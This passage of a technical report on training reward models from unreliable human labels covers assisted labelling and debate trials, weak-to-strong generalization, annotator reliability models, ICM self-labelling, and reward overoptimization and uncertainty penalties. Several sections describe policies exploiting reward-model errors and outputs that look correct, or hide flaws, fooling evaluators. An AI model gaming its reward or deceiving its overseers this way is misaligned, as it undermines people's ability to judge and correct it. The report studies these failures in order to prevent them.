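| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly lower than with no help |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they relied on it too much. Their accuracy improved most where the AI was right but fell where it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing the verdict and a confidence figure without the reasoning led to the same over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments side by side caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, perhaps because people had twice as much to read.

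These experiments also included a form of breaking the task into parts, since the AI's reasoning listed each claim in the sentence and assessed it separately. Adding the list brought no significant gain. But the AI both split the sentence and assessed the claims, so people might still do better if they judged each claim themselves.

### Practice and time

In a later round, unassisted individuals from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, making about 30% fewer mistakes. They had more practice by then, and some weaker raters may have dropped out. They may also have spent longer on each rating, since the later round averaged 13 ratings an hour across its assisted and unassisted groups, compared with 25 in the first. Nobody assigned practice or time at random, so the study can't separate their effects.

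For these more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. This also weakens the 84.5% result in the earlier table, because people from previous rounds could join that experiment, and practice probably accounts for some of the gain over 71.3%. A developer should repeat such a comparison as annotators gain experience, and always include a comparison group that works at the same time without help.

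### When only a few people can judge

For some tasks, no amount of evidence will make an ordinary annotator reliable. Paying for more votes can even do harm. *REALM* (2026) reports that when unreliable annotators dominated a data set on toxic comments, majority voting gave 66.6% accuracy, while training on the unaggregated labels gave 70.8%. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, in which case only the best annotations can improve them.

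Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to use scarce expert judgement more efficiently on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each text a written critique and a score.

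Their method trains the policy against a cheap reward model for a while, collects fresh critiques of the policy's latest outputs, updates the reward model with them, and continues. They compared two ways of updating it: putting a grading guide based on the critiques in its prompt, or fine-tuning it on the critiques. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each recovered. The full improvement came from having the expert score every output, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements:

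| How the reward model used expert critiques | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Grading guide in the prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the fine-tuning runs that used the fewest labels needed 3,000 expert judgements to start and 1,500 more at each update. At 20 minutes per judgement, the first batch would take a person 1,000 hours.

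The written critiques were worth collecting. On the story task, a reward model trained on the same amount of data but only on the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of every update. One trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. Choosing texts for feedback by how much the reward model's grades varied, or by how far they differed from the expert's, worked no better than choosing at random.

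The main limitation is that the expert was a model. People may be less consistent, and they get tired. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Test the help before relying on it

The main objection to assisted labelling is that it can make annotators more confident without making them more accurate, so more wrong labels pass the confidence filters.

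Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found this in a trial with known answers. They asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half held sceptical ones. In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, yet people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation became 20 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In 140 sessions, the adviser was wrong and the person had started out right, and in about half of these the person gave up the correct answer.

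In the other condition, two AI advisers argued opposite sides over three rounds and people could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The researchers also computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser.

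Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar contrast on little-known scientific and technical developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%. Starting accuracy was low partly because the study gave about half the participants a false general belief. Still, people were wrong 42% of the time even after debate, which is too often for their answers to serve as reference labels. Replacing people with a weaker AI judge is risky too, since debate lowered one such model's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

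Debate helped in both of these trials but not in DeepMind's, which used a single, long round. A developer therefore has to test the exact form of help that annotators will use. The trial needs pairs with reference labels, annotators assigned at random to work with or without the help, and a record of each answer and its confidence. The help should be wrong about as often as it will be in real use. Suppose each group makes 200 judgements, with these invented results:

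| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements the annotator was sure of | 60 | 140 |
| Correct judgements, out of 200 | 120 | 122 |
| Wrong judgements among the sure ones | 9 (15%) | 42 (30%) |

Total accuracy hardly changed, and the error rate among confident labels doubled. Without reference labels, the team would see only the first row and conclude that the help had more than doubled its usable data.

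Such a trial only works for questions that have a correct answer. When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted a summary of the DeepMind work, a commenter objected that people answer hard questions differently in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. The researchers replied that people are still the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to elicit, and suggested deliberation and judges from varied backgrounds. On a question of values, a trial can measure whether people's answers are stable, but there is no reference label to compare them with.

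### The order of spending

The developer should first buy reference labels for testing, because without them it can't tell whether anything it buys later has worked. Ye and Benton's prompt-based method used most of its expert judgements for testing. For the story task, each grading guide drew on 10 critiques, while choosing among the guides took 800 judgements and each check on the policy's progress took another 100.

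Suppose the budget is $50,000 and a specialist's answer costs $33, as in the earlier example. A test set of 362 pairs, the size worked out earlier, then costs about $12,000, so one set of hard medical cases and one of hard code reviews cost about $24,000 together. The trial of assistance can reuse these pairs, but none of them should enter the training data.

The remaining $26,000 can buy training labels where the reward model's errors cost the most, which may not be where it errs most often. Suppose it judges 1,000 hard medical cases and 1,000 hard code reviews each month. If it gets 30% of the medical cases wrong, at $50 per mistake, the loss is $15,000. If it gets 40% of the code reviews wrong, at $10 per mistake, the loss is only $4,000, so the medical cases should be labeled first.

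Buying these labels in batches is better than buying them all at once. A batch of 300 medical labels costs about $10,000. If retraining on that batch cuts the medical error rate from 30% to 25%, it saves $2,500 a month. To save as much on code reviews, a batch would have to cut their error rate by 25 points. When a new batch no longer lowers the error rate enough to pay for itself, the money should go to the next topic. Pairs that the specialists also can't settle stay in the coverage gap regardless of the budget.

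## Use unreliable labels, or none, on the hard cases

Developers can't afford reliable labels for every hard case. For the rest, they can rely on the labels people felt sure about, or try to learn from the hard cases anyway. They could train on labels that are often wrong, model how those labels go wrong, use people's comparisons to repair other training data, or have a language model label the cases.

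Any of these methods has to beat a reward model trained on the confident labels alone. Most of the experiments used a different baseline, such as the accuracy of the weak labeller, so their headline figures don't show whether the methods beat that model.

### Train a strong model on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) let a small language model play the part of the fallible human. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those weak labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels, to get a ceiling. Their measure is:

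share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 76% has recovered 80% of the gap, and one that scores 62% has recovered 10%. Hase and colleagues used a similar ratio, but measured the gap from an untrained model's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues found roughly those shares on two kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family. The first was a set of 22 language tasks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25% of the gap, and adding a "confidence loss" raised this to nearly 80%. The second was reward modelling on the preference data behind ChatGPT, where ordinary training usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The fair comparison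 for ordinary training is therefore 25% against 10%, and the rest of the difference comes from the confidence loss.

Another method, which moves from the weak model to the strong one through models of intermediate size, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling. The best result on reward modelling came from extra training without labels, but most of the problem remained unsolved. The "correct" labels in that test were people's choices, so it could not show whether the strong model judged better than people do.

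The confidence loss rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. A simple version trains the student on an average of the weak label and the student's current choice. Suppose the student puts the chance that response a is better at 80%, but the weak label is b. Ordinary training pulls the 80% towards zero. If the label and the student's choice have equal weight, training pulls it only towards 50%, so one wrong label is less likely to reverse a correct judgement.

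The confidence loss has the same weakness as Cao and colleagues' reliability estimates. If the student already scores answers higher for looking correct, it will learn less from the weak labels that happen to be right.

Without the confidence loss, students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On reward modelling, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap. Burns and colleagues don't count early stopping of this kind as a valid method because it requires correct labels. A developer who has some reference labels can use it, as long as the final test uses different ones.

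Human errors may be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, whereas their student models may not have been able to easily predict a small model's mistakes. In their first experiments on this question, students recovered less of the gap when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate.

The share recovered also doesn't show whether the student beats a reward model trained on confident labels alone, which is the comparison that matters here. Suppose such a model scores 65% on the hard pairs in the example above. The student that scored 62% has beaten its supervisor, but the developer would have done better without the weak labels. Hase and colleagues found a similar result for some science questions, where training on cleaner labels for easy questions worked better than training on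 noisier labels for hard ones.

### Transfer what training changed

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak model can help a stronger one even when imitating the weak model would make the stronger one worse. The weak model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already improved through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The stronger model, with 7 billion parameters, started at 56.7%, and training it to imitate the weak model lowered its score to about 50%.

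The researchers then transferred only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the weak model:

shift = log(probability after training / probability before training)

Suppose training raised the weak model's probability of one response from 2% to 8% and lowered that of another from 30% to 15%. Imitating the weak model would favour the second response, because it is still more likely. The shift, which is the log of the new probability divided by the old, favours the first, at log(4) = 1.39 against log(0.5) = −0.69. When the researchers used the shift as the reward, the larger model rose to 63.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model that began at 72.5%, far above the weak model, rose to 77.6%.

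Under the usual assumptions about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the shift equals the weak model's reward, apart from scale and a constant for each prompt. The method therefore also passes on the reward's faults. The reward here came from an answer key, so this result does not show that unreliable preference labels are safe to use. A weak model trained to please hurried readers would pass on a preference for whatever pleases them.

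### Model how reliable an annotator is on each case

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats every vote as equally informative. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) proposes adjusting the formula for how well an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. When annotators were likely to be unreliable, preference models trained this way gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods.

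Factuality is a good test because people tend to underweight it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for responses with separate ratings of the errors in those responses, and found that factual errors and inconsistency affected the overall score much less than other errors did.

One way to write such an adjustment multiplies the difference in scores by a reliability factor, k:

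P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(k × (r(a) − r(b)))

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses this form, with a factor k that depends on information about the annotator. The model is the ordinary one when k = 1, but when k = 0 the annotator votes at random and the vote has no effect on training.

This can raise the value of factuality. Suppose two answers differ only in one factual error, and annotators choose the accurate answer 88% of the time on familiar topics and 60% on unfamiliar ones. If the data contain equally many of each, an ordinary reward model that penalizes the error equally everywhere predicts the average, 74%. That corresponds to a lead of 1.05 points for the accurate answer. If k is instead 1 for familiar topics and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones, a lead of 2 points fits both rates, since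 sigmoid(1 × 2) is 88% and sigmoid(0.2 × 2) is 60%. The same votes then produce nearly twice the penalty for a factual error.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes another form, in which the annotator reports the opposite of the model's prediction with some fixed probability. If q is the chance of an unflipped report and d is the score difference, then:

P(a preferred to b) = q × sigmoid(d) + (1 − q) × sigmoid(−d)

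The two forms can agree for one pair and differ widely for another:

| True lead of a over b | Reliability factor, k = 0.2 | Flip model, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 59% |
| 4 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 98% | 70% |

With a reliability factor, even a poor annotator notices a big enough difference between two responses. This is plausible for essays, where some faults are more obvious than others. Flips can happen however big the difference is, so they suit a bug that the annotator can't detect, no matter how much damage it would do. The chance of a flip can also vary from pair to pair, as it does in a version of DPO by Xu, Ye and colleagues.

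We can't tell from the votes alone how reliable the annotators were. The predictions stay the same if we double every k and halve every score difference, or if we reverse the sign of both, which turns good annotators and good answers into bad ones. Liu and colleagues can separate reliability from score differences only because they assume one part of the reliability factor is known in advance. In practice, we would have to get that information from a sample of hard pairs with reference labels.

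The adjustment does harm if k is positive and the annotators are wrong more often than right. Suppose they choose the inaccurate answer 60% of the time on unfamiliar topics. On those pairs, ordinary training scores the wrong answer 0.4 points higher than the right one. With k = 0.2, the best fit increases that lead to 2 points. A negative k would correct this, but choosing one requires good evidence that the annotators are usually wrong.

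Training only on confident labels is equivalent to setting k to zero on every other pair. A higher k can give better results if annotators choose the better answer more than half the time, including on pairs where the worse answer looks better.

### Model what the evaluator believed

An evaluator who approves a program with a hidden flaw may have perfectly sensible values and simply not know about the flaw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator thought the program did. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues described such beliefs as probabilities over complete sequences of events. The newer paper uses a list of features instead, on the grounds that people are unlikely to form probabilities over whole sequences:

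evaluator's score = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present × how much the evaluator values it)

The true value is the same sum, taken over the features that are actually present. A developer who knows which features the evaluator believes are present may be able to infer from the scores how much the evaluator values each feature. The developer can then score outputs that the evaluator would misjudge.

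This invented example is a small version of one of theirs:

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator notices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works | It works | 3 |
| B | It works, with a hidden vulnerability | It works | 3 |
| C | It works, with an obvious vulnerability | It works, with a vulnerability | −2 |

A developer who wants to know how the evaluator values a vulnerability gets a different answer from each combination of data and method:

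| Programs used | Scores taken at face value | Scores matched to beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | Any value fits |
| A, B and C | −2.5 | −5 |
| A and C | −5 | −5 |

A reward model trained only on programs A and B, with the scores taken at face value, learns that vulnerabilities don't matter. Interpreting each score according to what the evaluator believed about the program avoids that mistake, but doesn't determine how vulnerabilities should affect the reward. Even a reward for adding them would fit the scores. Program C resolves this because the evaluator noticed a vulnerability in it.

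Lang and Forré prove that the scores identify the true reward if the real features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator perceived in the scored outputs. Without prior knowledge of the evaluator's values, this condition is also necessary. Such knowledge can replace some of the data. In one of their examples, a child scores stories with four relevant features, and three stories are enough if the developer already knows that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness.

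In the last row of the table, dropping the misjudged program gives the same correct answer as modelling the evaluator's belief about it. The same is true of Lang and Forré's own coding example, where the other four programs already determine all four values. Belief modelling improves on confident labels only if a misjudged case contains something that the well-judged ones lack. For example, if every elegant program in the data had a hidden vulnerability, those programs' scores could still show how much the evaluator values elegance.

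A developer would rarely know exactly what an evaluator believed. Lang and Forré show that a broader belief model also works if it can express every combination of true values and scores that the exact model can, and if the scores still leave only one answer. A broader model may leave more answers open. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large language model, but this has not yet been tested in experiments. Their main results also assume that evaluators give exact scores and that values add up feature by feature.

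### Use comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Before preference training, developers usually train a language model to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. On difficult tasks the demonstrations contain errors too, and the model learns them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use people's comparisons to correct these examples:

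1. Train a model on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative answer to each prompt.
3. Ask the evaluator to compare the alternative with the demonstration, and keep the preferred one.
4. Train a new model on the updated demonstrations.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Most of the experiments used small language models as the unreliable supervisors, which wrote demonstrations and compared answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Larger models trained on the faulty demonstrations did better than their supervisors, which extends weak-to-strong generalization from classification to writing. They still did much worse than models trained on correct demonstrations.

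DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse, while label refinement improved results in all four set-ups. The gains were modest, at most 3.5 percentage points in one of the mathematics set-ups and 8 points on database queries. Refinement also beat DPO in a further study with people working under time limits.

Ye and colleagues propose that the methods differ in how far they let the model move. DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With a weak penalty, the model overoptimized the unreliable comparisons. With a strong one, it stayed too close to a starting model that had learned from faulty demonstrations, so it couldn't unlearn their errors. Label refinement trains a new model each round, which can differ a lot from the last one without being optimized for an unreliable score. DPO improved the model when the researchers gave it perfectly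 reliable comparisons, so the unreliability of the comparisons was a large part of the problem.

A rough calculation shows how unreliable the evaluator can be. Suppose 600 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct, 65% of the model's alternatives are correct, and errors in the two are independent. In 260 cases only the alternative is correct, and in 210 only the demonstration is. An evaluator who picks the correct one 70% of the time makes 182 good replacements and 63 bad ones:

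| Evaluator picks the correct answer | Correct demonstrations after one round |
|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 719 |
| 50% | 625 |
| 40% | 578 |

Even choosing by coin toss improves the data slightly, because the alternatives are better on average. But if the evaluator is right less than about 45% of the time, the data get worse. That can happen on hard cases where the wrong answer looks better, and each round then gives the model more convincing errors to imitate.

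This method uses the same comparisons to improve the policy instead of training a reward model. It is worth trying when the demonstrations are faulty and the evaluators are unreliable but right more often than not. The simplest alternative, in keeping with training on confident labels, is to replace a demonstration only when the evaluator is sure.

### Let the model label the cases itself

A language model may already know which of two answers is better, even if no available annotator does. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to extract that knowledge without any human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives each candidate set this score:

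score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The constant α balances the two parts. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, one marks A as better than B and the other marks B as better than A. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can end up giving every case the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

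The paper's illustration includes the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. If the model is given the first claim labelled true, it can predict that the second is also true, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. Labelling one true and the other false would make each label harder to predict.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible with thousands of cases, so ICM searches step by step:

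1. Give a few cases, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another case, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others, and resolve any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount D, keep the change with probability e^(−D/T).
5. Repeat, lowering T as the search goes on.

The fourth step lets the search escape poor early choices. When T is 10, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points. That chance falls to 8% by the time T has dropped to 2. Accuracy fell only moderately even when the researchers started with eight wrong labels.

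The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels:

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is a claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
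| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the third task, which is the closest to ordinary reward modelling, ICM's labels scored 2.5 points higher than labels from one person per pair when both were judged against the majority vote of four people.

The researchers chose the blog task because language models are much better at it than people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but the labels were right for only 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs. A team that measured only consistency would have trusted them. When the researchers put these labels in the prompt as examples, the model fell short of the accuracy it was capable of, while ICM came within a point of the accuracy achieved by training on correct labels.

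Wen, Ankner and colleagues also labelled 5,000 preference pairs this way for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so the comparison would not have revealed a bias towards convincing answers if both reward models shared it.

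ICM cannot recover a preference that the model has no information about. The researchers built a set of paired poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It would have the same problem with a company's own rules, or with users whose wishes differ from what the model has learned to associate with a good answer.

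### Does ICM find the right rule?

A forum comment argues for using ICM on the hard cases, where reliable labels are too expensive and training on unreliable ones teaches a model to exploit them. It argues that good behaviour on hard tasks is the most natural generalization of good behaviour on easy ones, and that ICM finds the most natural generalization. ICM should therefore teach the model what reliable labels would have taught it.

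The argument needs "natural" to mean the same thing in both places. For ICM, the natural labels are the ones that a particular language model can best predict from one another, and nothing in the score refers to whether they are correct. In the example of 100 hard pairs, one could label the correct answer as better every time, or the answer that looks correct. Neither set contains a contradiction. Suppose the model can predict the correctness labels with 80% probability each and the looks-correct labels with 95%. Before multiplying by α, their scores are:

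correctness: 100 × log(0.80) = −22.3

looks correct: 100 × log(0.95) = −5.1

ICM would choose the second. This problem could get worse on harder questions, because it takes more work to check whether an answer is correct, while how it looks remains easy to see.

The results on common misconceptions count in ICM's favour. Popular belief is often wrong on that benchmark's questions, so a model that labelled claims by what people tend to think should have done badly. ICM came close to the result obtained with correct labels when it used the 70-billion-parameter model, but fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter one. In the blog task, ICM's labels also followed the truth rather than the annotators' guesses.

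But these are tasks whose answers the larger models represent well. In Canavan and colleagues' stress tests, most methods tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. What is natural can also differ between models, as it did between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that ICM finds a rule the model already represents well, which is sometimes the intended one.

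Adding the confident labels to the search would not help, because both rules predict them equally well. A few reference labels on pairs where the rules disagree could help. Suppose ICM must keep the correct labels on 20 pairs where the wrong answer looks better, and that the looks-correct rule gives each of those labels a 5% chance. Those labels add 20 × log(0.05) = −59.9 to the looks-correct rule's score and −4.5 to the correctness rule's. The totals are then −65.0 for the looks-correct rule and −26.8 for the correctness rule, so the correctness rule scores higher.

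Seven such pairs would be enough in this example, but the number needed grows with the number of hard pairs, reaching 62 for 1,000 hard pairs. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't treat the 20 pairs as exceptions, though the persistence of the length rule in GENIES suggests it might. Nobody seems to have tested this variant.

### Test the extra labels against the confident ones

Whichever method a developer chooses, the deciding experiment is small. Train one reward model on the confident labels and another, from the same starting model, on those labels plus the new ones. Then test both on the same hard pairs with reference labels, and split the results by which answer looks better. The figures below are invented:

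| Training labels | Correct answer looks better (262 pairs) | Wrong answer looks better (100 pairs) | All 362 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 210 right (80%) | 40 right (40%) | 69% |
| Confident plus weak labels on hard cases | 241 right (92%) | 25 right (25%) | 73% |

The extra labels raised overall accuracy by 4 points, but they did so by strengthening the reward model's preference for answers that look correct. The developer should therefore reject the labels.

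The reference labels can also help decide what to try first. If annotators choose the better answer on clearly more than half of the hard pairs, and on at least half of those where the worse answer looks better, their labels are worth using with a reliability factor or for repairing demonstrations. If they do no better than chance, their votes contain little useful information, and ICM with some fixed reference labels is the more promising experiment. If they are usually wrong, their labels should be left out. If the extra labels don't help, the confident labels alone are the better training set, and the reward model's scores on the hard cases remain extrapolations.

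## Limit optimization where the reward model is unsure

A reward model that extrapolates on only 5% of a policy's outputs can look accurate in an ordinary test. Best-of-n sampling makes those outputs matter far more, because the chance that n draws include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5% for n = 1, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64.

Such an output does harm only if it wins. Its score is the score it deserves plus an error, and it wins wrongly if the error exceeds the gap between its deserved score and the best score among the other candidates. Suppose deserved scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and one in ten of the extrapolated outputs (0.5% of all outputs) gets a 4 regardless of quality:

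| n | Draws include an extrapolated output | Average of the best deserved score | Draws include an undeserved 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 56% | 1.8 | 8% |
| 64 | 96% | 2.3 | 27% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 3.0 | 92% |

Only about 3 outputs in 100,000 deserve a score of 4 or more, so an output wrongly given a 4 nearly always scores highest. Someone testing single outputs would see this error once in 200 tries, but best-of-512 would select it about nine times in ten.

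Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Its usual form includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. Fully optimized, it gives each output a new probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(score / β)

In the example above, the share of outputs with an undeserved 4 rises from 0.5% to 14% when β = 1, and to 67% when β = 0.5.

### How far optimization can go

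Researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites from earlier work. The bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.2 for n = 512.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimization this way in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they could compare the score the policy was optimizing with the score it was supposed to improve. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall when they trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied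 the amount of preference data, but found no simple law for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the average gain in true quality has this upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the log term, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. More data raises the limit slowly. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

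To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on its choices. For each smaller model, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly separates the two. It rules out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57.1%.

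The formula counts only relevant comparisons, and the invented audit table had none for hard code reviews. With pM = 0, the limit on the gain is zero, however many labels the developer has for other topics. That limit is too pessimistic for a real reward model, because the formula assumes that labels for some responses give no information about the rest. A network that generalizes well could do better, but the developer can't tell how much better from the number of easy labels. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies or use human labels.

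### Three ways to estimate doubt

A standard reward model outputs a score with no indication of how reliable it is. Developers have three main ways to add one.

An ensemble is a group of reward models, or of final layers on one shared network, with different random starting points. The average of their scores is used as the score, and the spread of their scores (the standard deviation) is used to estimate doubt. The spread can mislead because a score has no natural zero. If one member scores two answers 3 and 2 and another scores them 103 and 102, they agree that the first answer leads by 1, but their scores for each answer differ by 100. The developer therefore has to centre each member's scores on zero, or measure the spread of the lead instead. Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of the spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in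 RLHF*, calculate that with five members, the typical error in the variance (the squared spread) is about 71% of its true value.

A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and calculates how well the data pin down the weights of the layer that produces the score. Let v be the difference between the network's internal states for two responses. The doubt about the lead is then:

spread = √(vᵀ H⁻¹ v)

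In a common simplified version, the matrix H is the sum of v vᵀ over all training pairs, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The spread is large when two responses differ in a way that the training pairs did not.

This method can distinguish between the two rules from the start of the report if the network's internal state records both whether an answer is correct and whether it looks correct. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 on both features in all 1,000 confident pairs, so v = (1, 1). With a constant of 1, another pair of that kind has a spread of 0.03. A pair in which the correct answer looks worse has v = (1, −1) and a spread of 1.41, about 45 times as large. If the network records only how an answer looks, the spread is 0.03 for both pairs, and the method gives no warning.

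The third approach measures how far a response is from familiar ones. For example, a developer can train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal state on typical responses, and this network's error tends to be larger on unusual ones. The reward model can still score an unusual response accurately, so developers can use distance to choose which scores to check, but not to determine which are wrong.

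### Doubt that more labels would remove

Suppose a reward model looks at two pairs of answers and, for each pair, predicts a 60% chance that people prefer the first answer. One pair contains recipes, and thousands of similar pairs show that people split 60–40. The other contains proofs unlike anything in the training data, and the true figure could be 10% or 95%. More labels from people who can judge proofs would narrow the estimate for the proofs, while more labels for the recipes would only confirm that people disagree.

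Researchers call doubt about a proof epistemic uncertainty and disagreement over which recipe is better aleatoric uncertainty. Penalizing uncertainty or using a stronger judge makes sense only when the uncertainty is epistemic, since no judge can determine which recipe people *should* prefer.

Training on confident labels makes the two harder to tell apart. A unanimity filter can turn a 60–40 split into an 88–12 one, as shown earlier, so the reward model may predict a clear winner on a matter of taste. The probes in Canavan and colleagues' tests were similarly overconfident about political claims.

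### No method wins everywhere

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: an ensemble of final layers, an ensemble of lightly fine-tuned models, a Bayesian last layer, and a method that measures how much a DPO-trained network's scores change when random parts of it are switched off. The researchers trained each on three preference data sets and tested it on RewardBench.

Each method gives a range of plausible scores for a response, and a choice counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. If T choices are right and F are wrong, the ranking score is:

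ranking score = confident and right / (T + 0.2F) − confident and wrong / (F + 0.2T)

For example, a reward model might get 80 of 100 pairs right and be confident on 40 of those 80. It would score 0.42 if it were also confident on 2 of its 20 mistakes, and 0.20 if it were confident on 10 of them.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of final layers on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods did much better on top of a network already trained as a reward model than on a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

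That advice has a drawback for a developer with a coverage gap, because if every final layer sits on the same ready-made reward model, they all start with its blind spots. The study also tested the estimates only on RewardBench and did not use them to train a policy. Before relying on such an estimate, a developer should compute the ranking score on hard pairs with reference labels.

### Subtract a penalty for doubt

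The simplest use of an uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from the score. Suppose response A has an average score of 2.0 with a spread of 0.2, and response B has 2.6 with a spread of 0.9:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Average − spread | 1.8 | 1.7 | A |
| Average − variance / (2β), with β = 1 | 1.98 | 2.20 | B |
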